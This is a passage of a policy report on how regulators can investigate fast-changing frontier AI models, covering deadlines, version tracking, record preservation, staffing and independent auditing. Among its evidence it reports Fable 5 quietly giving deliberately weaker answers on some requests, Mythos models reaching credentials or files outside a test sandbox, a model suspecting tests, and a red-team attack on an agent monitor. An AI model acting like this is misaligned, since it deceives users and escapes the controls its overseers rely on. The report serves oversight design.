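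In the EU, a developer has at least 21 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission sets the deadline for the earlier request for information. If it allowed 45 days for that request, the two periods would take up at least 66 of the 69 days for which Fable 5.1 was the latest version. The Commission would have at most three days left to write the questions, read the answers, test the model, draft its findings and decide. A developer can ask for more time, but the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation, and losing evidence about a model due for replacement might count as harm.

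The AI Office's first round of questions spanned two Anthropic releases. The office sent the questions in late August, days before Anthropic released the 5.1 models. When Virkkunen reported on 9 November that every company had answered the security questions, Anthropic was releasing 5.2. Anthropic may have replied much earlier, but an answer about the model on sale in August could have been two versions out of date by the time the office had every company's answers.

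### The same name, a different system

A regulator can tell from a new version number that something has changed. But developers also alter system prompts, filters and tools without changing the name, and they can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards almost immediately after release. At launch, the model gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without notifying the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that after sharp criticism from developers and researchers, Anthropic made the model refuse such requests or pass them to a less capable model, and notify the user in either case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) already referred to the "initial version" of these safeguards in a list of changes dated 11 June, two days after the release. An engineer who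 tested the model on launch day might have mistaken the hidden limit for a lack of ability, and could not have reproduced the result after the change.

Users often suspect such changes but can't prove them. By April 2026 they had complained for weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). They might have been right, or they might have been giving it harder tasks. A regulator could tell which only with a dated record of every change to the weights, prompts, filters and tools.

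Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that an agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it can reach and what permissions it has. A model can therefore become more dangerous when a customer connects it to their payment system, even though its weights haven't changed and there is no new version for a regulator to notice.

A test result applies to one combination of these parts during one period. To extend it to the next version, the regulator has to retest or show that the cause is still there. Suppose an inquiry finds that a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice in 4% of long conversations because its filter reads only the latest message. The developer then rewrites the system prompt. If the code history shows that the filter has not changed, the fault probably remains, although the new prompt might prevent the advice. The regulator could check by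 running 100 new conversations, which is far less work than the original inquiry. If the rate were still 4%, at least one of them would fail about 98% of the time.

A law could instead presume that a proven fault continues until the developer shows otherwise. This would be reasonable for a large developer, which holds the records. A small developer with poor records might be punished for a fault it had already fixed.

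Sometimes a model changes too much between versions for any presumption to hold. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A regulator that published Mythos 5's June figure in November would have overstated the current model's rate more than twelvefold. The real fall may be smaller, though, because Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than earlier Claude models did.

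### What an old version can still prove

Evidence about a retired model is enough when the rule concerns what a company did, knew or promised at the time. Deception is the clearest case. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC (2026) argues that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort an AI system's outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes, contrary to what they led people to expect. Replacing the model with a better one would not undo the deception. Such a case depends on the company's claims and the model's outputs from the same dates, so somebody must have kept the outputs.

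The FTC's chatbot order covered replaced versions as well as current ones. It required companies to give the dates on which they launched and dropped each free or paid version. Wherever the order told them to "describe in detail", they had to explain every material change during the period, with its date and the reason for it. The order also covered earlier drafts of documents and the contents of version control systems, which record each change to a program's code. Engineers could use these records to reconstruct what was running on a given day, even if the company has since replaced it.

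A test result can show what a company knew only from the date the test was run. If Anthropic had measured the 39% rate before it released Mythos 5, the result would prove that it knew of the problem at launch. Running the old model again in November only to compare it with 5.2 would not show what the company knew in June.

X's changes to Grok also don't end the Commission's case, because they don't affect whether X assessed the risks before launching the features. When the case opened, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that limiting some of Grok's functions to paying subscribers changed nothing, Sigmalive reported.

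Evidence about an older model gives much weaker support to an order about the model now on sale. Tests of Fable 5 might justify a fine for conduct in June, but the Commission would have trouble using them to justify ordering the withdrawal of Fable 5.2.

### The argument for taking time

A company that sees the evidence before publication can point out mistakes in it. In October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers' accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to Geo.tv's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts can take hours to link, so much of the testing might have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had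 produced a timely alert. A regulator that heard this objection before publishing could have linked every account, waited a day, rerun the test and published a result that was harder to dispute.

Shortening the reply periods would also save little time. The 66 days in the earlier calculation are only about 9% of a two-year inquiry, so most of the delay must come from elsewhere, such as the regulator's own analysis and its talks with the company. Giving the developer less time to respond would weaken its defence, and the inquiry would still finish several model versions behind.

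The Commission can fine a company under the AI Act even after the company retires the product, because it has five years from the end of a breach to do so. The Act bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing developer might face a larger maximum by the time the Commission decides. Geo.tv reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, which had both existed for well over a decade, to settle claims that it had designed the services to addict children.

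These are good reasons not to rush a fine, but they matter less to a teenager who is using the chatbot during the inquiry. A developer may also treat a distant penalty as a cost of launching first. A long inquiry doesn't guarantee a sound decision either. A court annulled the Garante's fine, for example.

### Keeping the old version

A preservation order for a model's weights adds little to a developer's storage costs. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. To run the model again, engineers also need the old prompts, filters, software and suitable chips, so the order should name them all. Each extra copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft.

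Conversations disappear faster. Anthropic requires customers of its Mythos models to accept 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring. If it deletes the data after that, an order in mid-October would come too late for a conversation in early September. Anthropic has agreed to retain no data from some security customers, so there would be nothing to preserve. An order to start storing those conversations would force Anthropic to break its promise to customers whom nobody suspects of anything. Even an ordinary preservation order means keeping private chats that users expected to be deleted, so limiting the order to a sample or to certain dates would do less harm.

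The Commission can order companies to preserve records under the Digital Services Act, as it did for Grok, but its 2026 rules on general-purpose models do not mention preservation orders. The AI Office would therefore have to quickly request the records themselves.

### Standing duties or case-by-case demands?

A standing duty makes every developer report at fixed moments, whether or not a regulator suspects a problem. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not, sets several such duties for models with systemic risk. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a developer gives the AI Office a safety framework and then, by the time it releases a model, a report on that version's test results and safeguards. A developer acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late. That three-week delay would have taken up almost a third of Fable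 5.1's time as the latest version, but the AI Office would still have the report sooner than an answer to a 45-day demand.

The developer decides much of what goes into the report, because the code lets it choose the tests and safeguards it considers appropriate. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that a report can be accurate when the developer writes it and still miss what agents later do. Incident reports cover some of this behaviour, but the duty to report applies only when someone can establish a causal link to the model. This is difficult if the harm came from a combination of the model, an outside tool and a customer's settings.

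Standing duties also place the same burden on every developer, whether or not it has done anything wrong. If ten developers updated their models at Anthropic's pace, they would send the AI Office nearly 50 reports a year, most of them about models with no serious fault. Officials might file them unread. A case-by-case demand falls only on a company that the regulator has reason to question, and it can force the company to disclose information it would prefer to leave out. But this process starts late, and the regulator may spend weeks learning which versions exist.

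Standing duties to file information and case-by-case demands work better together. If a developer has already filed a version's fingerprint, system prompt and test scores, the AI Office can demand the transcripts behind one score and reasonably allow a week instead of 45 days. If a regulator can manage only one approach, standing duties seem better for the few most capable models, whose faults could do great harm before anyone complained, while case-by-case demands suit the many smaller products.

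A duty to report still needs enforcement. Whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching the Grok features is a very simple question for a regulator, yet the Commission had published no finding more than ten months after opening the case. Vergnolle asks what Europe can expect in disputes over more contested content if it cannot enforce the law in a case about sexual images of children.

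The Commission's rules provide for a live data feed, which would be quicker than any report. Gardhouse and colleagues favour continuing visibility into how agents behave over one-off reports. A feed could show when a filter changed and how often it blocked a request, but not always why. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean the new filter makes fewer mistakes, but a weaker filter would produce the same drop. The regulator would have to investigate to find out which had happened, and raising an alarm at every such change would waste its own time and the developer's. The regulator would learn more from a feed of actual conversations, but this would give the government continuous access to people's private questions.

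### Acting before the evidence is complete

Interim measures let a regulator restrict a model before finishing its inquiry. They are the only remedy here that protects users within days, but they carry the greatest risk of error.

Suppose a quick test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and one suspected model in ten is dangerous. Among 1,000 suspected models, the test would flag 90 dangerous ones and 90 safe ones, so half of the resulting restrictions would be mistakes. Running a second, equally accurate test on the flagged models and restricting only those flagged again would reduce the mistaken restrictions to nine, if the two tests' errors were independent. It would also take longer and raise the number of dangerous models missed from 10 to 19.

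A regulator's mistake does more harm when a model is soon replaced. When the US government used export controls against Fable 5, the model was offline for 19 of its 84 days as the latest version, or nearly a quarter. Winning in court later would not give a developer that time back. An interim order would be fairer if it restricted only the dangerous function, expired after a few weeks unless new evidence supported it, and gave the developer an early chance to reply.

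### Judging the process instead of the model

A finding about how a developer works can remain useful after a model is replaced. If an inquiry shows that a company changes its filters without testing them, an order to test before every change will still make sense for the next model. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar advantage in the California and New York laws, which base the heaviest duties on the developer's characteristics rather than on one model. However, this approach can leave out small companies with very capable agents.

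A sound process can still produce a dangerous model. Anthropic ran the same sandbox test on Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so a finding that the company tests for escapes would have been true of both the model with a 39% rate and the one with 3.1%. A useful order would therefore also require a result, such as a maximum failure rate on a test that each new version must take. Even then, the developer might train its models to pass that particular test, and it would have to comply with the order even for later models without the fault that prompted it.

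The Commission can partly correct for this by reopening a closed case, for instance if a developer's measures prove ineffective or the model's systemic risks change significantly. This prevents a developer from using an old finding to protect a much riskier successor. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* pointed out that, under the draft rules, developers also face uncertainty after their cases close.

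## Do regulators have the people, or should others do the testing?

Most regulators have too few engineers to test frontier models regularly. A regulator that can't do the work itself can appoint outside experts, have the developer pay for an audit, or rely on evaluators who work inside the company. All three bring in skilled people, but in the last two the developer often chooses who examines it.

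### How many people regulators have

By mid-2026 the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 31 July the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies, AP reported. Some may fill posts that were already planned. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office was planning 53 posts in November 2025. If all 38 are in addition to the existing staff and nobody leaves, the office will have about 180 people.

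Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The AI Office's total staff is close to that number but includes people who do other work, such as promoting AI in Europe. The 40-odd people in its safety unit are a better comparison, although colleagues elsewhere in the office also deal with models. METR now has six people working inside Anthropic. Covering seven developers as closely would take 42 people, about as many as the whole safety unit has.

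Britain has more testers than the European Commission, but many of them work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which cannot compel developers to provide evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put AISI's technical staff at over 100 and its funding at £66 million a year. Ofcom said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technology specialists, including about 60 in AI, but they also cover broadcasting, telecoms and social media. When the Commission opened its algorithm centre in Seville in 2023, it planned a staff of about 30.

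In the US, the FTC planned in 2023 to increase its technologists from about 10 to 22. In early 2025 it dismissed around a dozen employees, including some from the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff*. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), last updated on 5 December 2025, still lists the office, under an acting head, Ian Mason. The FTC does not appear to have published the office's current size.

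The FTC's technical staff has probably not grown. About 250 people left the agency in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly twice the usual number, according to the *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (Gould, 2026). Gould, the agency's acting inspector general, wrote in February that it was bringing in 15 lawyers, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians. In June the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he wanted a larger budget for lawsuits and for hiring economists, lawyers and paralegals, but neither he nor Gould listed engineers among the hires.

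The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending and payments in the US, lost about 20 technologists in 2025, roughly as many as the FTC had hoped to employ.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. Most US federal employees could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, and a leading AI developer may pay an experienced researcher several times that, partly in shares. Public bodies also compete with one another for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, credits the government with setting up the institute to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy.

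Hiring rules further limit whom regulators can recruit. EU institutions generally employ only EU citizens, but much of the experience in testing frontier models is in Britain and America. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation groups formed in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, were in those two countries. Some work also requires a security clearance. The NSA's test of models' hacking ability is classified, so an engineer without clearance could not read or check it. Vetting can take months, and a specialist with another offer may take it instead of waiting.

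Engineers also need money for computing. Ten inquiries on the scale of METR's into the Hugging Face attack would use about $4 million in API credits, or 7% of the AI Office's funding, which Transformer puts at $55 million (€46.5 million). The office could afford that, but it would have to choose its cases carefully. A developer could supply free credits, as OpenAI did for METR, but a regulator that accepted them would depend on the company it was investigating.

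Many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would examine. US federal employees generally may not work on a matter that affects their own finances, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding every shareholder would leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the company and have everyone else disclose theirs. A regulator could do the same, but a court might distrust evidence from a tester whose savings depend on the result.

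Finally, a government can dismiss in a week a team that took years to recruit, as the cuts of 2025 showed. Those dismissed may be reluctant to return even if a later government restores their posts.

### Who chooses, who pays and who answers for mistakes?

Regulators can arrange testing in four main ways, and they differ most in how much control the developer has.

| | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | What access does the law secure? | Who answers for mistakes? |
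|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own staff | Regulator | Taxpayers or an industry levy | Everything the regulator can compel | Regulator, in court and before legislators |
| Experts the regulator appoints | Usually the regulator | Regulator in the EU; the company for a British skilled-person report | The regulator's access, which the expert uses for it | Regulator for its decision; the expert can lose the appointment |
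| Audits the developer pays for | Usually the developer | Developer | Varies by law; contracts settle much of it | Auditor, as far as the contract or licence provides |
| Evaluators resident in the company | Developer | Donors or the developer | None at present | No public body |

### Testing by the regulator's own staff

A regulator's own engineers can start work on the day a complaint arrives, use what they learned about a developer's logs in the next case, and keep the test questions secret. They also don't risk losing a contract with the developer.

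Aviation shows the risk of relying on the company's own people. Brundage and colleagues recount how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated more and more of its work, until Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests during certification, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. In 2020 Congress restricted self-certification of safety-critical systems.

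The FAA had every legal power it needed to check the aircraft. Brundage and colleagues conclude that a regulator without its own expertise risks becoming a "rubber stamp". An agency that buys all its AI testing from contractors runs the same risk, so it needs government staff who can tell when a contractor's report is wrong.

In-house experts can also save money. Expert witnesses have strained the FTC's budget for years. According to Gould, the agency's competition bureau used its own experts in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025, and lawyers who want an outside expert now have to explain why an in-house one won't do. Competition cases mostly call for economists, and the FTC already employs many of them. It would have to recruit AI engineers first, so the saving from using them might be smaller.

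A small unit can't cover every subject, though. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons needs a virologist, and a regulator that runs two such tests a year has too little work to keep one busy. Companies may also object when the same agency tests a product, brings the case and decides it. The tax software company Intuit appealed against an FTC order, arguing partly that the commission was both accuser and judge.

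### Experts the regulator appoints

Appointing specialists solves the virologist problem. The regulator pays an expert for a few weeks at a market rate, outside its normal pay scale, and can choose someone else for the next case. It still decides what to test, and its legal powers still apply. Of the three ways to use outsiders, this gives the developer the least control. Experts also don't have to give up their careers for a permanent government post that might disappear after an election.

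The Commission can draw on the Scientific Panel, whose members serve for two years and include specialists in frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

But regulators have few people to appoint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised groups and government institutes employ a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, at 15 to 20. If several regulators opened large inquiries in the same month, they would soon be approaching the same people, some of whom would already be working for the developer under investigation.

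*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research describing social ties between evaluators and developers' staff, and similar views about which AI risks matter. Even an honest, financially independent expert can fail to test for a harm that nobody in this circle takes seriously. To find such harms, a regulator might need teachers, doctors or disabled users on the team.

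Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic science, where laboratories test their analysts' skill with known samples. Where possible, organisers mix these into the normal workload so that analysts don't know which cases are tests. A regulator could similarly test experts on a model with a planted fault, like those in *AuditBench*. This could reveal an expert's weaknesses to the regulator before a developer's lawyers find them.

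### Audits the developer pays for

Illinois has gone furthest in the US towards compulsory audits. From 2028, large frontier developers there must hire a competent and financially independent auditor every year. California will give official status to organisations that verify AI systems but does not require any developer to use one.

Making developers pay for audits seems fair, since they profit from the models and know most about the risks, but it creates a problem when they also choose the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors who relied on those ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages lost heavily when house prices fell.

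An auditor may also want to keep selling a client other services. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. After Enron collapsed in scandal, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to clients and created a public board to inspect the auditors.

A rule against paying for a favourable result would not be enough, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Other professions try to limit this dependence by treating a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To keep every client below 15%, an auditor needs at least seven clients, and one that specialises in frontier AI might struggle to find that many. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the limit may need to be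 higher, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund and that a separate administrator select and pay the testers. Testers would bid for the work with a written plan that names the version of the system and the evidence they need. If the developer objected to a request for evidence, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Testers could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding its records.

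Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own environmental auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much paying auditors centrally mattered. It is also harder to repeat a measurement of a chatbot's advice than one of smoke.

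Most of the bodies that Kalkar and colleagues propose do not exist yet, and creating them could take years. Separate organisations would license the testers, certify individuals, write standards, validate methods, hold the money and settle disputes. That looks like too many organisations for a field with a few hundred testers, and some of the best evaluators might end up supervising evaluations instead of doing them. A simpler version, in which an existing regulator picks the auditor and bills the developer, would provide much of the benefit.

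The law has to specify what happens when an audit is wrong, whoever chooses the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a tester whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the work at its own expense and could lose its official status. A federal draft in June 2026 would instead have protected licensed organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Such protection might attract more firms, but a careless one would have little to fear beyond losing its licence. Under a pilot scheme in Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use this as supporting evidence in civil cases, so a mistaken pass could make it harder for someone the product harmed to win in court.

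### Evaluators inside the company

Resident evaluators work in the developer's offices, or remotely with similar access, and can talk to staff and use internal systems much as an employee would. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders could hardly have done this securely, or at all, using only material a company can send them. Resident evaluators can also follow up an unexpected finding immediately, without drafting another request.

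By October, Anthropic had given six METR staff members company computers, office space and access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove information in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, by contrast needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

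Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Both arrangements place outsiders inside a company, but a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot remove the examiner, while no law requires Anthropic to keep hosting METR or any other developer to admit it. The draft SAFE AI Act would come closer to the banking model by putting government evaluators inside AI companies.

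Supervisors who work inside a company can grow too close to it, even when they have legal powers over it. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review how it had supervised banks. Beim's 2009 report found that supervisors had often deferred to the banks they were meant to challenge. Rotating staff regularly would help, but newcomers need time to learn a developer's systems, and regulators have few people to rotate.

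Funding is another difficulty. METR is funded by donations and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that companies do give it access to models and free usage. The former White House adviser David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic directly pays its other resident evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

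On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments use AI, so it might not meet that condition if much of this work involves Anthropic's models.

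Regulators must compete with well-funded companies for evaluators. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, more than the FTC's entire 2026 budget of $383.6 million. If the money trains hundreds of new evaluators, regulators may eventually be able to hire some of them. Until then, it gives the few existing evaluators another reason to work for the industry.

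Resident evaluators have no duty to report to a regulator unless a law or contract creates one. Charnock and colleagues want them to publish detailed findings at least every three months and to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. They also propose that, as the practice matures, evaluators alert a government body when the company's own procedures fail. A regulator could use such a warning to decide what to demand, but it would still need its own engineers to establish whether a law had been broken.

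### What to keep and what to buy

A regulator can safely contract out much of the testing. Contractors can write specialised questions, run thousands of conversations and read the transcripts. The regulator's own staff should choose which version of the model to test, set the pass mark, keep some of the questions secret, and repeat a sample of the contractors' work. A core team of 20 or 30 engineers might manage this for a few developers at a time. The AI Office already has enough people to try it, but the FTC would probably need to rebuild its technology office first.

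A levy could pay for both. If ten large developers each contributed €5 million a year, the total would be €50 million, more than the €46.5 million that Transformer reported for the AI Office. A company with €20 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.025% of it. The levy would pay for outside specialists and computing, though it would not by itself raise the ceiling on public salaries.

Drug companies have helped pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines since 1992. The companies do not choose the reviewers, but the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years. A levy on AI developers would be safer if legislators set the amount without such negotiations, and if a developer under investigation could not reduce or delay its payment.
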